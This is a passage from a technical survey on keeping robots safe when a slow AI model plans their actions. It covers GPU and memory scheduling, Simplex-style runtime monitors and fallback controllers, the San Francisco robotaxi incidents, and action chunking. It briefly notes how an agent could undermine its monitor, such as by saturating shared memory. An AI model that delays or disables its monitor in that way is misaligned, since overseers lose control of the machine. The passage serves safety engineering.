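Zhang and Mueller built a budget server that holds kernels back before they reach the GPU, without changing the driver. It predicts how long each kernel will take and releases background work only when there is time to spare. In their tests, 99.85% of urgent jobs met their deadlines, compared with 98.4% for an earlier method that divided up the GPU's cores. At 30 camera images a second, a 99.85% rate means about one missed deadline every 22 seconds.

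Another way to shorten the wait is to split a neural network into stages and switch tasks between stages. *DARIS* (Babaei, 2025) did this on a desktop GPU with 50% more work than it could handle. No high-priority task missed a deadline in the main experiments, but this isn't guaranteed, because the scheduler relies on the longest recent running times rather than proven bounds.

Engineers can also divide the GPU between programs. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares three Nvidia methods for doing this. The most effective, Multi-Instance GPU, gives each program its own cores and its own part of the memory system. On a data-centre GPU, it nearly eliminated late results for a medium-sized network, but some still occurred with a larger one.

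The small Jetson boards in the study did not support that method, so Martín and colleagues used Green Contexts, which reserve cores for each program but leave the memory shared. On the smallest board, two networks running together drew nearly all the power the board could supply. The GPU's clock speed fell by about half at times, and many results were late even though each network had its own cores. On a board with more power to spare, the same division worked almost perfectly. A designer therefore has to check power as well as cores and memory.

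Predictable accelerators fit response-time analysis much better. Aromolo, Salamini and colleagues used a configurable chip with three cores for neural networks in *Time-Predictable Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks on FPGA SoCs with Multi-Core DPUs*. The chip's standard software runs requests in order of arrival, so with the robot's three tasks on one core, any of them could take 2 + 5 + 30 = 37 ms. The researchers added priorities and split each network into chunks, so an urgent task waits for at most one chunk of a less urgent one. Their response-time analysis uses that chunk's running time as the blocking time.

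Aromolo and colleagues also gave each core a fixed share of the memory traffic. To find the WCET of a chunk, they ran it while special circuits flooded the memory with requests in place of the other two cores. This is much better than measuring on an otherwise idle machine, but they still had to measure because the manufacturer does not publish the design of the cores. The cores also suit image networks better than large language models.

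### Sharing memory with a language model

Even if the monitor and the controller never use the GPU, a language model can slow them down through shared memory, as Mei and colleagues found with their camera task. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) studied this on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer whose CPU and GPU share one memory. Typical robot tasks on the CPU, such as mapping nearby obstacles, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long while a language model generated text on the GPU. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the same tasks did not slow down.

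A robot task can miss its deadline even if the standard pause command is sent to the model whenever the task is running, because the command takes effect only after the current token. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 69 to 74 ms per token, and the robot tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 ms. When Zhang and Ma paused the model this way, the worst-affected task missed 84.8% of its deadlines.

Their scheduler, Ripple, pauses the model between layers instead. One token from this model consists of 37 units of work, which are 36 layers and a final output step, and a single unit takes between 1.7 and 8.4 ms. The scheduler then has to decide how many units to allow while a robot task is running. The computer has no way to measure or limit memory traffic directly, but the size of a layer shows how much data it will read, about 0.39 gigabytes (GB) in this model. For each run of a robot task, Ripple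 calculates a budget of GPU memory traffic:

budget = (*D* − *a*) / *κ*

where

- *D* is the task's deadline
- *a* is a cautious estimate of how long the task takes without GPU traffic
- *κ* (kappa) is the extra delay caused by each gigabyte the GPU reads or writes

For example, if a task has a deadline of 50 ms, takes 40 ms on its own and slows by 4 ms per gigabyte, its budget is 2.5 GB, enough for six layers. Ripple releases the budget gradually while the task runs. When several robot tasks overlap, it counts each layer against all their budgets and stays within the smallest remaining one. After every run, Ripple updates *a* and *κ* from the time the task took.

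Zhang and Ma tested four combinations of robot tasks and models, each with seven deadline settings. They allowed each robot task to miss at most 2% of its deadlines, and Ripple met this target in every test. It also met every deadline for a second model that examined camera images. None of the existing methods they tested did so consistently. In one comparison, Ripple's worst task missed 0.78% of its deadlines while the language model generated 7.0 tokens per second. The best of the other methods missed 21.5% of deadlines and generated 6.2 tokens per second.

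When other programs began to read heavily from memory, one robot task missed at most about 1% of its deadlines with the updates on and more than 60% with them off.

This protection slows the planner. A 200-token plan takes 29 seconds at 7 tokens per second, about twice as long as at 69 to 74 ms per token. Zhang and Ma based most of the deadlines on measured running times, not on a hazard, so the tests show how well Ripple performs with little spare time but not whether a particular robot would be safe.

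As in Kang's tests, a 2% limit is not a hard guarantee, and Ripple detects a new source of delay only after it has slowed a task down. If a monitor must never be late, the designer could run it on a separate processor with its own memory, or prove that it meets its deadline even under the heaviest memory traffic the model can cause.

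## Handing control to a fallback in time

A monitor that always runs on schedule still has to pass control to the fallback controller while there is time to prevent harm. Engineers usually arrange this handover with the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s for trying out new control software on dangerous machines. It repeats four steps:

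1. The agent proposes a command, such as a speed and a steering angle. If it is still working on a new plan, it uses its latest one.
2. The fallback controller works out its own command, which is often just to brake.
3. The monitor reads the sensors and checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe if the agent stayed in control a little longer.
4. The switch sends the agent's command to the motors if the check succeeds, and the fallback controller's command if it fails.

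*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system of this kind saved a student F-16 pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The automatic system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

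The main controller in that case was a human. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof is the same whatever the main controller is, so it doesn't get harder as the controller grows more complex. A developer can therefore replace one language model with another without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

### The switching rule

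A machine's failure can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check that the machine is in the recoverable set and will still be there when the fallback controller takes effect.

Let *T* be the time between checks, and *δ* (delta) the longest time from a sensor reading to the moment the fallback controller's command takes effect. The rule is:

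The agent keeps control only if every state the machine can reach within *T* + *δ* lies in the recoverable set.

"Can reach" covers any command the agent might give, because nobody can reliably predict what a large learned model will do.

Suppose a delivery robot is driving towards a parked van at its top speed of 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². The monitor checks the distance every 50 ms and needs 10 ms to reach a decision, and the brakes take 100 ms to act.

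- Stopping distance: 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 m
- Longest time before the brakes act: 50 + 10 + 100 = 160 ms
- Distance covered in that time: 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 m
- Clearance at which the monitor must switch: 2.32 m

If the monitor measures 2.33 m, it leaves the agent in control. At the next check the robot is 2.23 m from the van, and the monitor switches to the fallback. The robot travels another 0.22 m before the brakes act, so it starts braking at 2.01 m and stops just short of the van.

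If the robot had to wait 4 seconds for a language model's answer before deciding to stop, it would travel 8 metres before it began to brake. It would need 10 metres of clearance, which is rare on a busy pavement.

### Why the rule keeps the machine safe

The proof is by induction on the checks. The machine starts in a state that passes the check, so it stays in the recoverable set for at least *T* + *δ*, whatever the agent does. The next check comes after *T*. If it passes, the guarantee holds for another *T* + *δ*. If it fails, the fallback controller takes effect within *δ*, while the previous guarantee still holds. The fallback controller therefore starts from a recoverable state, from which it can by definition keep the machine safe.

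Neither the quality of the agent's plans nor the time it needs to make them appears in this argument, but the proof does depend on several assumptions:

- The recoverable set is correct. On a slippery surface where the robot brakes at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 metres to stop, not 2.
- The monitor's sensors detect the hazard and measure it accurately. If they can overestimate the distance by 0.2 m, the monitor has to switch at 2.52 m.
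- Other things move no faster than the designer allowed for. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 3.2 metres before it has stopped, which raises the switching distance to almost 5.6 metres.
- The monitor runs in every period, and the handover never takes longer than *δ*. The designer can establish this with response-time analysis.
- The agent cannot delay or disable the monitor, the switch or the fallback controller, for example by keeping the shared memory busy.
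- The fallback controller and the brakes work when the machine needs them.

### Computing the rule in time

For a robot that only has to brake, a simple formula describes the recoverable set. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the states in which the stopping distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. Finding the set for machines that steer, balance or fly requires more elaborate methods.

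One method is to calculate the set before the machine goes into service and store it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback controller, but checking a state against the stored result took a fraction of a millisecond on average. A stored set is usually smaller than the true one, so the monitor takes control from the agent earlier than necessary. To reduce this effect, the researchers calculated a separate set for each range of bends. The monitor uses only the sets for the bends just ahead, so a sharp bend elsewhere on the route doesn't restrict the agent on a straight stretch.

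Real-time reachability calculates in every cycle where the machine could go from its current state. It is less conservative because it covers only that state, but the calculation adds a small error margin at each step, and over a long look-ahead these margins can make the result too conservative again. According to Jäger and colleagues, accurate versions are usually too slow to run on board, and it is difficult to guarantee that they finish within the control period.

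Barrier functions correct the agent's commands instead of replacing the agent. A barrier function gives every state a number *h*, which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For the robot, *h* can be the clearance minus the stopping distance. A filter then makes the smallest change to the agent's command that satisfies

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* (alpha) sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. With *α* at 1 per second and no delays, a robot travelling at 2 m/s may hold its speed 4 metres from the van but not accelerate. At 3 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 2 metres at full strength. This is smoother than the Simplex rule, which leaves the agent free until 2.32 metres and then brakes hard.

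The filter must solve an optimisation problem every cycle. For some machines this is quick and predictable, but for others the running time is hard to bound, and the problem may have no solution. Near the edge of the safe region, small changes in the sensor readings can also turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited braking and steering is still an open problem.

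*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove anything about the fallback controller in advance. In each cycle, the agent proposes one command, and a second planner extends it into a sequence that ends in a permanently safe state, such as being stopped at the side of the road. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and the machine carries out the sequence's first command. If the sequence is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the previously stored sequence.

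The machine stays safe even if both planners are wrong, as long as it starts with a safe sequence and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. Mehmood and colleagues also prove this by induction, since the monitor only replaces one safe sequence with another. They note that a monitor could trivially achieve safety by rejecting everything, so they prove a second theorem that gives conditions under which the agent always keeps control. In one of their simulations, neural networks flew 15 F-16s across a circle, and two collided. With the monitor, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

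The methods differ most in what happens when the check is late. Looking up a stored set takes so little time that a late check is unlikely. If a reachability calculation or barrier filter is late, the machine has no result to act on, so the designer needs another fallback. Black-Box Simplex already has one in the stored sequence, so a slow check makes the machine more cautious but not less safe. The method needs an accurate model of the machine and a state in which the machine can remain indefinitely. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that aeroplanes fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes.

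### Experiments on real robots

The proof holds only for the delays and movements it includes. In 4,000 idealised simulations, Jäger and colleagues made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. A monitor that predicted one 50 ms step ahead kept the robot within 1 metre of its path in all of them. But when they injected faults on a real robot driving in circles, it strayed more than 11 metres with the same monitor.

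| Look-ahead | Handovers to the fallback | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The idealised model left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. The longer look-ahead effectively adds this missing time to *δ*. But the researchers found the 0.75 seconds by trial, so the real robot has good test results but no proof. They suggest restoring the proof by including these effects in the offline calculation.

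They also tested the monitor with a neural network that had learned to drive from human demonstrations. In three runs on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The fallback controller took over about once per run, for at most about a second. Three runs are too few to show how often the fallback would take over in daily use.

Over 81,749 cycles, the monitor itself took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, almost 150 times as long. Even the slowest cycle fits easily into a 50 ms period, but Jäger and colleagues have no proven upper bound on the running time and call for a formal timing analysis.

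### The cost of switching and the return of control

An earlier simulation shows how much a cautious monitor can reduce performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, stopped training a neural network early so that it would drive badly. On a track with sharp corners, the network alone strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path. Adding the monitor and fallback controller cut the maximum to 0.94 metres, within the 1 metre limit, but the average speed fell from 0.81 to 0.50 m/s.

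The fallback controller alone averaged 0.49 m/s and strayed at most 0.54 metres from its path, so on this track the network made the robot hardly any faster and took it further off course. A fully trained network also gained almost nothing there. On a gently curving track, the trained network drove at 0.54 m/s with or without the monitor, which suggests that the monitor hardly ever intervened. Protecting an agent in this way is worthwhile only if the agent usually stays well inside the recoverable set.

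The 0.94-metre deviation was also larger than the analysis had predicted. The researchers had estimated the recoverable set from 1.19 million simulations, and in those that started inside the set, the robot never strayed more than 0.68 metres from its path. However, the random practice paths had not included corners as sharp as those on the track. The robot stayed within its limit only because the limit left room for this error.

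Much of the lost speed came from the rule for returning control. After each handover, the fallback controller kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it had taken to settle in the simulations. In the 2026 experiments, the robot instead returned control as soon as it was close enough to its path, which often took only a few seconds.

In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller kept control permanently once it took over. Phan and colleagues propose two ways to return control to the agent. The monitor can simulate the agent for a short time and return control if no new handover would follow, or it can wait until the machine is a set distance inside the boundary. Neither rule affects safety, because the switching rule still applies after the return, but a poor choice can make the machine switch back and forth. With a slow model, the agent may have made its latest plan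 before the handover, so it needs a new plan before it takes over again.

### Catching silence and catching danger

A watchdog timer triggers the fallback controller when the agent stops sending messages. It is simple and needs no model of the machine, but it doesn't check what the messages contain. If an agent repeats a command to drive into a wall every 50 ms, the watchdog will never react. A watchdog would not have helped in the Uber crash in Tempe either, because the software kept running while it misjudged the pedestrian's path. A state monitor triggers the fallback when the machine is in danger, whether the cause is a late plan, a wrong plan or an outside push.

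*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a neural network balances a pendulum upright. Every 2 ms, a monitor checks both whether the pendulum is still recoverable and whether the network has delivered a fresh command. The monitor calculates an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds, which takes less than half a microsecond. The fallback controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when the index falls below 0.1. This wide gap prevents rapid switching.

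The network and the monitor run in separate virtual machines on the same chip. The software that divides the chip reserves part of the cache and memory bandwidth for each, which addresses the interference that Mei and colleagues measured. The network also has no direct connection to the motor, so it can't bypass the switch. The network needs this supervision because the slowest of 10,000 responses took 3.98 ms, just under the 4 ms control period.

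In Nesti and colleagues' switching rule, the monitor checks the pendulum's current state but not the states it could reach before the next check. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting those states, but they omitted this step to save time and because their estimate of the recoverable set was very cautious. They saw no failures in extensive tests, though this is weaker evidence than a proof.

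The monitor can also fail silently. A designer can add a watchdog, in separate hardware, that applies the brakes if the monitor stops reporting. This works if braking is always safe.

### People as the fallback: the San Francisco blackout

Many driverless cars ask a remote human assistant for help when they are unsure what to do. A person can understand situations that no simple fallback controller can handle, but nobody can guarantee how quickly that person will answer.

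On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights in almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but confirmation requests surged and created a backlog.

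In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable problems for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, although some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to move it.

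The stationary cars didn't crash, but they put other people at risk. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

A fast connection doesn't prevent this kind of delay. In a later post about its remote assistants, Waymo (2026) reported median one-way delays of 150 ms for US staff and 250 ms for staff abroad, with about 70 people on duty at a time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they were responsible for some 3,000 robotaxis.

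If each request takes a human assistant 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait more than four minutes. The wait keeps growing until arrivals fall to 140 a minute, just as it does on an overloaded language-model server. Outsiders can't calculate the real figures because none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often its assistants intervene.

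Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That may be true of each car, but the design also made the whole fleet depend on one queue for help. A power cut makes many cars request help at once, so the designer can't treat their requests as independent.

Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there send fewer requests. These measures should reduce the load in another blackout, but they do not limit how long an answer can take, and they are not designed for every event that affects many cars at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026, after several robotaxis got stuck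 on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

A safer design would limit how long the car waits for the human assistant's answer and give the car something safe to do when time runs out. For instance, it could wait 20 seconds at a dark junction, then turn into a side street and park. The answer could make the journey quicker, but safety would not depend on it.

### When the fallback itself does harm

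The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether the cars in San Francisco had reached a safe state. The industry calls the stable, stopped state at the end of a fallback a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard, because a car arguably shouldn't qualify if it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver wouldn't. He also observed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Each blocked car can leave only after another moves, and a monitor that considers only its own car can't account for that.

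Pulling over would have been better than standing still in San Francisco, but it was much worse in an earlier accident there. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 6 metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash.

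Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many minor collisions, but only if nobody is under the car. In terms of the switching rule, the car was outside the recoverable set for pulling over, and the software did not detect this.

One remedy is to provide several fallback controllers, each with its own recoverable set, and let the monitor choose one whose set contains the current state. Jäger and colleagues did this with a slow and a fast version of their fallback controller. In simulation, the combination gave the main controller more freedom than either version alone. But all three failures with a half-second look-ahead occurred with the combination, when the monitor switched directly to the fast version. Each added fallback also requires further proofs and helps only if the monitor can identify which situation the machine is in.

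### Hazards that only the large model can recognise

The parked van is an easy case because a simple distance sensor can detect it. The same sensor may show nothing unusual where there is wet concrete, a fallen power cable or a police officer waving traffic back. If only the large model recognises such a hazard, the fallback controller can't respond until the model answers. The model's running time is then part of *δ*, and the safety argument again needs a useful bound on that time, which nobody can give.

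Even when the model's answer time is bounded, the delay in responding to a hazard can be twice that bound. Suppose the model takes up to 4 seconds to answer and examines a new camera image each time it finishes. If a hazard comes into view just after the model has taken an image, the model must finish its current answer and then produce another, which can take up to 8 seconds. At 2 m/s, the robot would travel 16 metres in that time and need 2 more to stop. If it can see wet concrete only from 5 metres away, it must drive no faster than about 0.6 m/s, less than half of walking speed.

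Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend Simplex for machines with large models in their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Their principle is to separate capability from authority. The model may propose anything, but it controls the machine only while a monitor can confirm that the conditions for safety hold. They also acknowledge that a monitor can't check every property, because some depend on information that isn't available at the time and others take too long to evaluate.

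The designer can have the monitor stop the robot for anything it does not recognise, but then the robot will also stop for puddles and plastic bags. Fear of such false alarms led Uber to suppress emergency braking. The designer can also train a small, fast network to detect one particular hazard. This gives a much better time bound, but the network will miss some cases, and it covers only hazards that somebody thought of. The remaining options are to drive slowly enough for the large model to respond in time or to keep the robot away from places where such hazards occur.

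### Actions without a safe stop

Some agents act on software instead of machines, and stopping them may not be safe or even possible. An agent can't take back a sent payment or a published password. If a monitor interrupts an agent halfway through moving customer records between databases, some records may be missing from both. In a power grid, an agent stopped after opening one switch but before closing another may leave a district without electricity.

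The switching rule still applies to irreversible steps, but the monitor has to use it before the step is taken, because such a step can immediately put the system outside the recoverable set, and no later handover can bring it back. The monitor should therefore hold each irreversible step until it has checked the predicted result. Where possible, the designer can also make steps reversible, for example by keeping the old records until the new ones are complete. The fallback is then to undo the unfinished work. If a step is both irreversible and urgent, such as cutting off part of a city to save the rest of the grid, the check also has to finish before the deadline, and waiting for the large model is not a safe default.

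## Replanning without a gap in safe control

A fallback controller keeps a robot safe when the agent is late, but a robot that switches to it for every late plan will spend much of its time braking. Designers therefore try to make late plans harmless. They can end every plan in a safe stop, give the robot a buffer of future actions to carry out while it waits, or let the slow model set only the rules that a fast controller follows.

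### Plans that end in a stop

Many motion planners divide time into short planning windows. The robot carries out one plan during each window and computes the next one in the background. *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019) sets out the steps for a four-rotor drone:

1. The drone predicts where it will be at the end of the window if it follows its current plan.
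2. It looks for a new plan that starts from the predicted position, avoids all obstacles and ends in a hover.
3. If it finds one before the window closes, it switches to the new plan.
4. If not, it carries out the rest of the old plan, which also ends in a hover.

The prediction in the first step accounts for planning time. A delivery robot moving at 2 m/s with a half-second planning window will have travelled a metre by the time its new plan is ready, so a plan that started from its current position would already be wrong.

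Suppose this robot brakes at 1 m/s². Under plan A, it drives for half a second and then brakes, stopping after 3 metres. While it drives the first metre, the planner works on plan B, which starts at the 1-metre mark and would stop the robot at the 4-metre mark. If plan B is ready in time, the robot switches to it without braking. Otherwise, it brakes as plan A prescribes and stops at the 3-metre mark.

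The safety argument is the same induction as for Black-Box Simplex. If the robot starts with a plan checked all the way to a stop, it always has such a plan, because at the end of each window it either switches to a new one or keeps the one it has. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies this argument to cars whose view is partly blocked.

If the planner is late or crashes, the only effect is that the robot stops. For this to work, the robot has to enforce the end of the window with a timer, and the part that follows the old plan has to keep running while the planner is busy.

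### What the stop requires

Each plan must be long enough to contain a complete stop. For a robot arm, *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020) sets the plan's length so that every joint has time to stop from its top speed after the planning window ends. For a passenger car, *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019) also requires the plan to be longer by any delay in the brakes' response.

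The sensors also have to see far enough. The robot plans from what it sees at the start of one window, drives through that window under the old plan and through the next under the new one, and may then have to brake. At speed *v*, with window *τ* (tau) and braking *a*, it therefore needs a clear view of at least

2*vτ* + *v*² / 2*a*

| Planning window | View needed at 2 m/s | View needed at 0.5 m/s |
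|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 s | 10 m | 2.1 m |
| 6 s | 26 m | 6.1 m |

A language model that takes up to six seconds can therefore plan for this robot safely, but the robot has to move very slowly on a pavement where it can see only about 6 metres ahead.

The robot must see further ahead when obstacles move. With the half-second window, it comes to rest at most three seconds after the sensor reading. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 4.5 metres in that time, so the distance it must see grows from 4 to 8.5 metres. If the whole of every plan had to avoid everywhere that nearby people could reach, the robot could hardly move in a crowd. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) reduces this problem by giving each driving behaviour two trajectories, the one the car intends to follow and a fail-safe one. The fail-safe trajectory has to avoid everywhere that other road users could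 reach, while the intended one only has to obey the traffic rules and the car's physical limits.

The designer also has to choose how hard the robot brakes in its fail-safe stop. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* points out that a comfortable stop takes longer, so the planner has to look further ahead and finds fewer acceptable plans. If the delivery robot braked at only 0.5 m/s², it would need 6 metres of clear view instead of 4. With 5 metres of clear view, the planner would reject every full-speed plan with a gentle stop but could accept one with a firm stop, which the robot would seldom have to carry out.

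Finally, the machine has to be able to stay in the state where the plan ends. Someone can still run into a stationary robot, so *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) aims to show that the robot would not be at fault in a collision, which is weaker than showing that no collision will happen. On a motorway, stopping in the lane would itself be dangerous. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model proposes driving actions, suggests ending the plan by switching on a cruise controller that provably keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Its checker goes through the proposals until it finds a safe one, and computes a fail-safe manoeuvre in parallel in case there is none. Switching to cruise control might have been better than stopping for some of the robotaxis that stood in live traffic in San Francisco, though a cruise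 controller cannot take a car through a dark junction.

This depends on how well the robot predicts its own motion. If it predicts that it will be at the 1-metre mark but wheel slip leaves it 10 centimetres to the side, it would start plan B from a position the planner never checked. The check has to allow for the largest likely error, and the robot has to reject the plan if the actual error is larger.

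### Action chunks and the buffer

Many robot arms run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In each inference, most of these models produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, rather than a complete plan that ends in a stop. The robot executes the chunk one action at a time.

In synchronous execution, the robot finishes one chunk of actions, takes a new camera image and waits for the model to produce the next chunk. The robot pauses unless the model finishes within one control step, which is 20 ms for a robot that acts 50 times a second. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0, a widely used model, takes 76 ms on a desktop graphics card. The robot therefore moves in bursts. This is harmless when an arm is stacking blocks, but an arm that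 pauses while pouring juice can overfill the cup.

In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The simplest version, called naive asynchronous execution, switches to the new chunk as soon as it arrives and skips the actions whose time has already passed. This can make the robot jerk. Suppose the old chunk was taking the arm round the left of a bottle, and the new one, computed from a slightly later image, goes round the right. Either path would work, but switching between them halfway may knock the bottle over.

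Real-time chunking avoids the jump by holding fixed the actions the robot will carry out during inference. The model generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture.

All versions of asynchronous execution need the next chunk to arrive before the current one runs out. Let *H* be the number of actions in a chunk, *E* the number of steps between one launch of the model and the next, and *d* the delay in steps from a launch to the arrival of its chunk. A chunk launched at step 0 contains actions for steps 0 to *H* − 1. The next launch is at step *E*, and its chunk arrives at step *E* + *d*. The robot never runs out of actions if

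*E* + *d* ≤ *H*

*JEPA-Tuner* (Qu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) states this condition and gives an example that just satisfies it, with chunks of 12 actions, launches every 8 steps and a delay of 4 steps.

At 50 actions a second, a chunk of *H* = 50 actions lasts one second. With *E* = 25, the model starts a new inference every 500 ms and has 500 ms to finish it. If it takes longer, the buffer empties and the fallback controller has to act.

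For a safety calculation, the designer should round the delay up to whole steps. Researchers usually round it down, so a delay of 510 ms counts as 25 steps and passes the test, although the chunk arrives 10 ms after the buffer has emptied.

If the model handles only one request at a time, a delay that recurs in every cycle also can't exceed *E*, because the next inference would start late. Together, the two conditions limit a recurring delay to half the chunk length, and *E* = 25 allows that maximum. A smaller *E* leaves more time for an occasional slow inference. With *E* = 10, a single inference could take 800 ms before the buffer emptied.

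Qu and colleagues also relax the condition by training the model to predict the robot's state and the relevant features of the scene at the handover, when the new chunk starts. The robot then skips no actions, and the delay only has to be at most *E*, which can be as large as *H*. The drone's first planning step works the same way, but here the prediction comes from a neural network and includes the surroundings, so it has no proven error margin.

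### How much delay robots tolerate

An arm can have a full buffer and still fail at its task because the actions in it are out of date. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared naive execution with real-time chunking and three other methods:

- Training-time chunking simulates delays during training, so that the model learns to continue from actions that are already fixed. It adds no computation when the robot runs.
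- VLASH calculates where the robot's own joints will be when the chunk arrives and gives the model that state instead of the current one.
- A2C2 adds a small second network, which corrects each action just before the robot carries it out, using the latest camera image.

The table shows approximate success rates for a robot arm on 40 simulated tasks. At 50 steps per second, a 20-step delay would be 400 ms.

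| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Naive asynchronous | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time chunking, trained for up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained for up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Real-time chunking performed best without delay but lost most of its advantage as the delay grew. A2C2 performed best at delays of 4 steps or more. This is plausible because the arm carried out all 50 actions of each chunk, so with a delay of 20 steps, the last action was based on an image almost 70 steps old. Only A2C2 used newer images during each chunk.

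VLASH's result probably overstates how well it would perform on a real robot. In these tests, the model received the robot's true future state from recorded demonstrations, information a real robot could not have. Agouzoul therefore treats the figures as an upper limit.

The ranking also depends on the task. A second set of tests used shorter chunks and had simple simulated machines throw, catch and balance objects. With a delay of 8 steps, A2C2 succeeded more than 90% of the time and naive execution less than 40%. Training-time chunking, which did poorly on the robot arm, was one of the steadiest methods in these tests. A designer therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose a method without testing that method on the robot's own tasks.

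All the tests used simulation and kept the delay constant within each run. Real delays vary, so a method trained for an 8-step delay may encounter a 3-step delay in one cycle and a 15-step delay in the next.

Published delay estimates can be optimistic too. Agouzoul cites a theoretical estimate of 53 ms, or 2 steps at 50 Hz, for π0 on a Jetson Thor board. *VLA-HWBench* measured 405 ms, or 21 steps, for the related model π0.5 on the same type of board. Some of the difference comes from the models and the software, but a designer who relied on the estimate would prepare for only about a tenth of the measured delay.

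The methods also add computation time. On one desktop graphics card, real-time chunking lengthened each inference from 405 to 470 ms. A2C2's correcting network took about 7 ms per action, which fits within a 20 ms control step.

### Smooth motion is not a safety guarantee

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses, but the robot may still react slowly to unexpected events. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the reaction time from the inference time *L* and the time *X* the robot spends executing actions before the next launch. As in the wet-concrete example, the reaction is slowest when an event happens just after a launch.

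| Execution | Quickest reaction | Slowest reaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | *L* | 2*L* + *X* | 1.5*L* + 0.5*X* |
| Asynchronous | *L* | *L* + *X* | *L* + 0.5*X* |

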